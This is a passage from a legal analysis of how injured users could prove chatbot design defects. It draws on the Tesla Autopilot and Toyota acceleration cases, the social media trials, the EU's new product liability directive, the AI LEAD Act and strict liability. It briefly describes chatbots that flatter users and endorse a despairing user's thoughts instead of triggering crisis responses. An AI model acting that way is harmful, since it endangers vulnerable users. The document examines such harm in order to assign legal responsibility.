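Tesla's argument about the experts matters most for AI cases. Its post-trial motion cited the official note to the 2023 amendment of Rule 702, under which judges should not leave flaws in an expert's method for the jury to weigh. Bloom did something similar to that with Moore's prediction about the lockout. If the Eleventh Circuit agrees with Tesla, plaintiffs in its states will need much firmer evidence of what a person would have done under another design. If it only reduces the punitive damages, Bloom's approach will stand.

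The appeal may be the best chance for some time to get a higher court's view. Many similar cases were dismissed or settled before trial, according to Fortune, and Tesla has since settled another suit over a death (Carscoops, *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*, 2026).

### Toyota's engine software

A decade earlier, hundreds of drivers had claimed that their Toyotas accelerated on their own. Toyota blamed floor mats, sticking pedals and drivers who pressed the wrong pedal. NASA engineers examined the electronics for the federal road safety regulator and found no fault that would explain the reports, though they could not rule one out.

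*Bookout v. Toyota* arose from a 2007 crash in Oklahoma, in which a 2005 Camry sped up as Jean Bookout was leaving a highway. The crash injured Bookout and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. The plaintiffs' software expert, Michael Barr, studied Toyota's source code in a secure room. He concluded that a small corruption of the engine computer's memory could stop one of its tasks, leaving the throttle open and disabling several safeguards meant to catch such a fault.

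Nobody could get this fault to occur on its own, so the plaintiffs' team deliberately corrupted a test car's memory and observed the throttle. The test showed what the fault would do, but not that it had occurred in Bookout's car, where it would have left no trace. The rest of the evidence was circumstantial, including long skid marks that suggested she had been trying to stop. In October 2013 the jury awarded $3 million in compensation, and Toyota settled before jurors could consider punitive damages.

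The same month, James Selna, a federal judge in California, refused to end *St. John v. Toyota*. Ida St. John's Camry, also a 2005 model, had crashed into a school building in Georgia. Toyota argued that her experts could not identify the exact software error or show that it had happened. Selna thought a jury could still infer a defect from the weaknesses in the code and the circumstances of the crash. Toyota soon began settling the remaining injury cases, so no jury ever drew that inference and no appeals court reviewed either ruling.

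Barr's work pointed to fairly conventional alternatives, such as better protection for the memory and a monitor that notices when any task stops. Other plaintiffs proposed a brake override, which cuts the engine's power when the driver presses both pedals. Some rivals already had one, and Toyota later added it. Yet in a Los Angeles trial over the death of Noriko Uno, also decided in October 2013, the jury cleared Toyota even though her family had a simple alternative already on the market. Even when an alternative is easy to prove feasible, a jury may not be persuaded that the car was defective or that the change would have saved anyone.

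### Social media

The plaintiffs in the California social media cases blame features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and frequent notifications for compulsive use and mental illness among teenagers. The possible alternatives are mostly simple, such as leaving these features off by default, limiting the time a child can spend on the platform, or checking ages properly. Proving what these alternatives would have changed for a particular teenager is much harder. Because of Section 230, plaintiffs also have to tie the harm to these features rather than to what other users post.

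In September 2025, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court admitted ten of the plaintiffs' eleven experts under *Sargon*. Much of their evidence concerned general causation. A ruling in March 2026 also excluded opinions from defence experts.

A young woman known as K.G.M., who had used YouTube and Instagram since childhood, brought the first of these cases to reach a verdict. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. In March 2026 the jury found YouTube and Meta, which owns Instagram, negligent and awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages.

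Kuhl had dismissed the strict product liability claims in 2023, so the case went to trial on negligence. Newspaper accounts of a "defective design" verdict can therefore mislead. The jurors had to decide whether the companies had been careless and whether this was a substantial factor in K.G.M.'s harm. They did not have to pick one feature, describe a safer version of it or find that this version would have prevented her harm. Plaintiffs in Texas must prove all of that, so they could take very little encouragement from the verdict, though some from the expert rulings.

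### How closely these products resemble a language model

*Benavides* suggests that it is easier to prove that a product's use could have been restricted to certain places than that its perception or response could have been changed. The record supports this on feasibility, since Tesla's own expert conceded that the company could have restricted Autopilot to certain roads, whereas the plaintiffs' experts could not describe a braking system that would have worked. But Judge Bloom let the jury hear about both, and the possibility of a restriction did not show whether McGee would have put his phone down. *Bookout* is a partial exception, because the plaintiffs won with a claim about how the software worked internally, though they did not have to show a jury a finished replacement.

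The closest chatbot equivalent of a road limit is a restriction on who may use the chatbot or for what, such as an age check on a companion app. A week-long lockout resembles suspending an account after repeated warnings. The braking claim is similar to the Raines' complaint that OpenAI did not act on its own self-harm scores. OpenAI could answer, as Tesla did, that software good enough to collect data may raise too many false alarms to be allowed to intervene. The Raines would need to measure those false alarms, which the *Benavides* plaintiffs did not do.

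None of this helps much with a claim about training. Autopilot also relies on trained neural networks to recognise objects, but the plaintiffs never proposed training them differently. They did argue that mistakes in AI software might count as manufacturing defects. Bloom rejected this because nothing suggested that McGee's car differed from Tesla's intended design.

Experts cannot read a language model's parameters the way Barr read Toyota's code, where he could follow a fault from one task to the next and compare the design with established engineering practice. But a chatbot plaintiff usually has a log of exactly what the system did, which Bookout lacked, and may be able to rerun the event. Selna was willing to let jurors infer a defect without proof of the exact mechanism, and that approach should therefore help plaintiffs whose experts can reproduce a harmful reply but cannot explain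 it.

Social media differs technically from AI chatbots, because autoplay is ordinary software that a programmer can turn off, but the injuries are the closest match. K.G.M.'s harm, like that of many chatbot users, developed over years of private use alongside other troubles and depended on her own behaviour. A chatbot plaintiff may find it easier to say where the harmful words came from, since the company's own model generated them, but will find it just as hard to show what would have happened with a safer version.

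## Rules that make the proof easier or replace it

A legislature can lower the standard of proof, move the burden to the developer (as California's risk-utility test partly does) or require a particular safeguard. It can also make developers pay without a finding of a defect. Judges can appoint neutral experts. The European Union has changed the rules of proof more than any US state, and its new law applies from 9 December 2026.

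### What counts as a defect in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Each of the 27 member states must write it into national law. The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the old rules still cover earlier products.

Most chatbots were on the market before that date. But the recitals (explanatory paragraphs) in the Council of the EU's text of the directive treat a substantially modified product as newly released on the day of the modification, even if the developer makes the change through an update. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a change is substantial under Article 4(18) if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a danger. A developer could argue that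 it had always planned to replace one model with the next.

Article 4(1) makes software a product, and recital 13 says that this includes AI systems and software used through the cloud. The EU therefore avoids most of the American argument over whether a chatbot is a service. Recital 13 also says that information is not a product, so developers may still argue that a harmful reply is only information. They could cite *Krone* (2021), in which an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader had a skin reaction, but the EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The user in the example case could answer that the complaint is about software that lacked a classifier, much as Garcia did in Florida.

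Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider the product's foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users and its ability to keep learning. The article does not require a reasonable alternative design. A safer later version does not by itself prove a defect (Article 7(3)), but it can be part of the evidence. Alternatives will probably still matter in practice. In a 2009 airbag case under the old rules, Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked whether a safer design had been technically possible and reasonable.

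### Disclosure and presumptions

Under Article 9, a claimant whose case is plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The developer can also ask for the claimant's evidence, such as medical records.

Recital 42 extends disclosure to documents the developer must create by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. A court could therefore order a table showing how often a high self-harm score led ChatGPT to do anything. It is less clear whether a court could order a new experiment, such as a rerun on a retired model. American discovery generally reaches further, but the European penalty for withholding evidence is harsher. If the developer fails to disclose what Article 9 requires, the court presumes that the product was defective. The claimant does not have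 to prove bad intent, whereas Rule 37(e) requires such proof for its harshest penalty.

The claimant still has to prove defect, damage and causation, but Article 10 contains five shortcuts:

| Article | What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | Use in the example case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10(2)(a) | The developer failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | Strong if the developer withholds its internal tests |
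| 10(2)(b) | The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm | Defect | Weak, because EU law appears to have no specific rule on crisis responses |
| 10(2)(c) | An obvious malfunction caused the harm | Defect | Doubtful, because the software ran as the developer built it |
| 10(3) | The product is defective and this kind of harm is typical of the defect | Causation | Depends on what courts find in similar cases |
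| 10(4) | Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causation is likely | Defect, causation or both | Good for the model's workings, less so for the user's own decision |

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

Article 10(4) is the rule most obviously written with AI in mind. Recital 48 lists machine learning among the things that can make proof excessively difficult, and says claimants do not have to explain how the AI system works or why it makes causation hard to prove. They only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

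By American standards, that helps claimants less than it seems to. According to the recital, national courts often demand a high degree of probability. A German judge, for example, ordinarily has to be convinced of a fact, which takes much more than a 51% probability. American plaintiffs win at 51%, so if European courts read "likely" as "more likely than not", the presumption mostly lowers the standard of proof to the one Americans already have.

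### Dangers that nobody could have discovered

Under Article 11(1)(e), a developer is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Under Recital 52, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the developer itself knew. The test covers the whole period the product was under the developer's control, and a developer that can still send out updates keeps that control. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers therefore can't rely on what people knew at launch if researchers reported the danger six months later.

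The defence is available only if nobody could have discovered the problem, so a developer can't rely on it just because nobody could have fixed the problem. In Texas or Louisiana, by contrast, a claim fails if no feasible alternative existed. Researchers have known for years that chatbots flatter users and can give dangerous replies in long conversations, so a developer could hardly call those failures undiscoverable, even if nobody knew how to stop them. This partly answers Weil's objection about dangers with no known remedy. But the claimant must still prove a defect, and a developer could argue that the public is not entitled to expect safety that nobody can provide.

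Article 18 lets member states drop this defence under certain conditions. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, that Hungary limits it for medicines, and that Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

### The example case in Germany

Suppose the user lives in Germany, and the developer released the chatbot there in January 2027, a month before the conversation. The log should be enough to make the claim plausible, so the court can order the developer to disclose its tests and any discussion of a crisis classifier. If the developer refuses, the court presumes the chatbot was defective, without the user having to hire anyone to build a prototype.

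If the developer discloses everything, the user can argue, as under California's consumer-expectations test, that people expect a chatbot not to endorse such despair. A working classifier would strengthen that argument by showing that the expectation was realistic. The developer's evidence about false alarms would count against the user, because the court has to consider all the circumstances.

Causation is harder. In the earlier calculation, a juror put the chance that the classifier would have prevented the attempt at 47%, or 52% if a rerun made it certain that the classifier would have raised a flag. At 52%, the user wins in an American court and loses under the ordinary German standard, but could win in Germany under Article 10(4). At 47%, the result depends on how low a probability the court will accept as "likely".

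The court might also refuse to apply Article 10(4) to this question. The article mainly covers technical or scientific complexity, and recital 48's examples include the link between a drug and an illness, and the inner workings of an AI system. Whether a despairing person would have called a helpline is uncertain for another reason. But the phrase "in particular due to" complexity leaves the user some room to argue that the article still applies.

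Article 10(3) could help the user much more. If a court decided that self-harm is a typical result of a chatbot endorsing despair, it would presume causation, and the developer would have to rebut the presumption. Under Recital 47, courts should rely mainly on similar cases, but so far there are many allegations and hardly any findings. The rule could also overcompensate, which was Kozinski's worry in the Bendectin case. On the simplest reading of the earlier figures, a developer that couldn't rebut the presumption in any case would pay for all four attempts per 10,000 users, even though the classifier would have prevented only one.

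Under Article 13, a developer could ask the court to reduce the damages because of the user's fault, though national courts would have to decide whether an act of despair counts as fault. The developer could not rely on terms of use that exclude its liability, because Article 15 forbids them.

### Which countries are ready

Reed Smith reported in the summer of 2026 that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law. Another twelve countries had prepared drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Finland and Sweden proposed a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive's ban on stricter or looser national rules.

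Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding (2026), *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026)). Austria is late, and its government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky (2026), *Neue Produkthaftung*). An injured person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. A claimant in a late country may therefore have to rely on the old national law, which judges should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

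A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made causation easier to prove in fault-based claims, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for a new AI liability law. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems directly, was already a full rulebook. The AI Act can help a claimant when a developer breaks a relevant safety rule, but it does not give injured people a general right to damages.

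### The AI LEAD Act

US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court. Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car, for which parents can sue the manufacturer, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*.

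The U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025) keeps the hardest part of the proof. Under section 101(b), a claimant must show that the foreseeable risks could have been "reduced or avoided by the adoption of a reasonable alternative design", which is close to the wording of the 1998 Restatement. The claimant does not need to show an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", a phrase the bill does not define. A court may also infer a defect without proof of a specific one if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not caused solely by something else.

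The bill ties the alternative design requirement to its claim for careless design and does not repeat it for its separate strict liability claim, so a plaintiff could argue that strict liability does not require an alternative design. The developer would reply that the requirement applies to strict liability too, because it refers to products that are "unreasonably dangerous", a term the bill otherwise uses in the strict liability claim.

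The bill would help a plaintiff in a state whose courts don't regard software as a product. It would override state law only where the two conflict and would let states give stronger protection, so Californians could probably keep their more favourable test. It would also cover injuries that happened before enactment, if the suit begins afterwards. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill as still in committee.

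Other proposals are narrower or less advanced. A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy addresses hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A House Democrat's draft is meant to make suits against developers easier (Law360, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* would create a state claim for defective AI design.

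### State laws that require a safeguard

A developer can hardly call a safeguard impracticable if the law requires it. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 243 has required companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. An injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York has required a similar protocol since November 2025, but leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

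The California law would help the user in the example case prove that a crisis response was feasible in 2026. In a negligence claim, breaking a safety law can also create a presumption that the developer was careless, if the law was meant to prevent this kind of injury to this kind of person. But the developer could deny that a general-purpose chatbot is a companion chatbot, although the definition covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. It could also argue that the crucial message, which mentioned no plan, did not express suicidal thoughts. The law sets no minimum detection rate, and the user would still have to prove that the violation caused the injury.

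A mandate can also set a low standard. A developer that shows a helpline banner beside a harmful reply might claim to have complied with the rule on referrals. Under the 1998 Restatement, a product that violates a safety law is defective with respect to the risk that law addresses, while compliance is only evidence in the maker's favour. The AI LEAD Act has the same rule. Texas gives compliance more weight by presuming that a maker who met a mandatory federal safety standard is not liable, though the plaintiff can rebut this by showing that the standard was inadequate.

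Another California law, AB 316, bars developers from using the defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

### Federal law could block these claims

Congress can override state law, which lawyers call preemption. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot repeal them. States have increasingly regulated AI anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the privacy group EPIC had contested every federal move towards preemption since the order.

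Two drafts in Congress could have more effect. A House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and it covers laws "related to AI development" (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). Senate negotiators have worked on a draft that would override state AI laws but impose a federal duty of care on AI companies (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Congress appears to have passed neither.

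Federal law can preempt state lawsuits as well as state statutes. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver argued that her 1987 car should have had an airbag. Federal rules at the time let carmakers choose among several restraints, and the Supreme Court held that a verdict requiring airbags would conflict with that choice. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court held that ordinary injury claims can count as state "requirements", and so barred a suit over a heart catheter that federal regulators had approved.

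The wording of any AI law will therefore matter. A ban on state laws "related to AI development" would most obviously threaten claims that a developer should have trained its model differently. If the claim is that the developer should have added a crisis classifier to a finished chatbot, it looks easier to argue that the claim concerns deployment. A clause that expressly preserves injury claims would help both kinds of claim, though such a clause did not save the suit in *Geier*.

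### Neutral experts

Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge appoint an expert who works for neither side. The expert reports to both parties, who can question the expert under oath and in front of the jury. In a civil case the judge usually decides how the parties share the cost. California's Evidence Code gives state judges a similar power, which could help in the coordinated San Francisco cases.

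The best-known example is the litigation over silicone breast implants, in which Judge Sam Pointer appointed a panel of four scientists in 1996 to review the evidence that implants caused disease of the immune system and connective tissue. Their 1998 report found no convincing link. Thousands of cases shared this question of general causation, and answering it separately in each one would have been expensive and produced inconsistent answers.

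In a chatbot case, a neutral expert could run the original model on the developer's machines, using a test plan both sides had seen, and report whether the classifier flags the crucial message. This would ease the developer's worry about handing its model to an opponent and the plaintiff's worry about trusting the developer's own tests. It would also make it harder for either side to choose a favorable starting point or grader.

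Jurors may give a neutral expert's opinion too much weight, however, especially if the judge tells them that the court appointed the expert. On a question that divides psychiatrists, such as how a chatbot should talk to someone in despair, appointing one psychiatrist would only hide the disagreement. Courts may also struggle to find specialists who understand large models and have no ties to an AI company.

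A federal judge can appoint a special master under Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The master could supervise access to the model, settle disputes about test settings and protect users' private chats. In a jury case, the master would not normally decide whether the design was defective.

Public testing bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute could also supply evidence or expertise. US federal evidence rules let judges admit factual findings from a legally authorised government investigation if the findings seem trustworthy. But these bodies have focused on dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons, and they do not certify that a chatbot is reasonably safe for a depressed adult.

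### What a published standard would prove

A published test with a pass mark could greatly reduce argument between the two sides. If a standard said that a crisis classifier must detect 90% of the crisis messages in a hidden test set, with a false alarm rate below 0.1%, an expert could test the developer's system and the alternative against the same target. But existing standards mostly describe how a company should manage risk. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers a company's management system for AI and sets no detection rate for suicidal messages.

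Even a precise standard would not settle a case in most states. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that radio weather reports would have warned them about. Few tugs carried reliable radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. This matters for AI because the companies that help write a standard may be those that would have to pay for a stricter one.

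An early version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have rewarded compliance more strongly by giving developers a defence against some injury claims if a private body had certified them. That would make liability easier to predict, but an injured user could lose their case because the certifier had never tested for the failure that caused the harm.

### Judging a product by its overall record

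Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, proposed a different measure for automated cars in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). All the cars in a fleet run the same driving software, so their combined record shows how safe the software's design is. He suggested that the design is reasonably safe if testing before sale shows that a fully working fleet is at least twice as safe as conventional cars. The maker would also have to warn buyers about the remaining risk and would still pay for crashes caused by broken hardware or programming errors.

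Under the proposal, courts would not have to decide how a trained system should have handled a particular moment on the road. But it departs from the marginal comparison in the risk-utility test. Suppose conventional cars cause 100 serious injuries over some distance, an automated fleet causes 40, and a cheap software change would have cut that to 30. The fleet easily passes Geistfeld's test even though its maker left out a worthwhile precaution.

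The proposal fits chatbots badly. A self-driving car replaces a human driver, whose crash rate insurers and regulators have measured for decades, but a chatbot may replace a friend, a diary, a search engine or nothing. If users of companion apps attempt suicide more often than other people, the reason may only be that lonely people choose such apps. Developers also seldom learn what happened after a conversation ended, whereas a crash leaves a police report. From July 2027, California will require companion chatbot operators to report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year, but those figures won't measure how many people the referrals saved.

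The proposal could work better for narrow tasks with countable results. For example, the error rate of an AI system that checks prescriptions could be compared with that of pharmacists.

Geistfeld's views may carry more weight because Geistfeld is the reporter, or lead drafter, for the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, announced in October 2024. The project is meant to produce Principles rather than a Restatement. The Institute usually addresses Principles to legislatures, agencies and companies, but also addresses them to courts when an area is too new to have much settled law. A draft becomes the Institute's official position only after its Council and members approve it, and even then courts don't have to follow it.

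### Paying without a defect

"Strict liability" in the AI LEAD Act, the EU directive and ordinary product law still requires a defect. A legislature could drop that requirement and make developers pay for any injury their systems cause. Nobody would then have to propose an alternative design, measure its false alarm rate or weigh its drawbacks for other users.

The best argument for strict liability comes from economics. Steven Shavell explained in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that a court deciding whether a defendant was negligent looks only at precautions it can observe, and rarely asks whether the defendant should have done less of the activity. Under strict liability, a developer pays for all the harm it causes, so it has a reason to find every worthwhile safeguard, including those no plaintiff's expert would think of, and to hold back a product whose harm exceeds its value.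 The developer also knows far more about its model than a jury can learn during a trial.

The existing American rule for activities like blasting is narrow. Under the Restatement that covers physical harm, it applies only to activities that are not in common use and that remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so extending the rule to chatbots would probably require a new statute. Weil's proposal for the most dangerous systems is more likely to fit the existing rule.

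Opponents can argue that developers would pay for the harm but collect only part of the benefit. A developer earns little more when its chatbot talks a thousand people through a bad night than when it helps them with spreadsheets, but every injury after a conversation about despair could lead to a large claim. The cheapest response might be to make the chatbot refuse to discuss despair at all. This objection seems strong for general-purpose chatbots and much weaker for an AI agent that damages strangers' computers, since those strangers never chose to use it and got nothing from it.

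Strict liability would also still require proof of causation, and could make causation harder to prove. In a defect case, the court asks what would have happened if the chatbot had used the classifier. If the plaintiff doesn't have to prove a defect, there is no alternative design to consider, so the natural comparison is with what would have happened if the user had no chatbot. The user in the example case had reasons for despair before opening the chatbot, and might have spent that evening alone without it.

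A compensation fund could avoid even this question. Since 1988 the US has paid for certain vaccine injuries from a fund financed by a tax on each dose. A person who develops a listed injury within a listed time does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it, though the government can defeat the claim by showing another cause. In return, the law protects vaccine makers from most suits, including claims of defective design, as the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). A similar list for chatbots would be hard to write. Severe allergic shock within hours of an injection is rare and usually has an obvious cause, but many people who attempt suicide will have used a chatbot that week for unrelated reasons.
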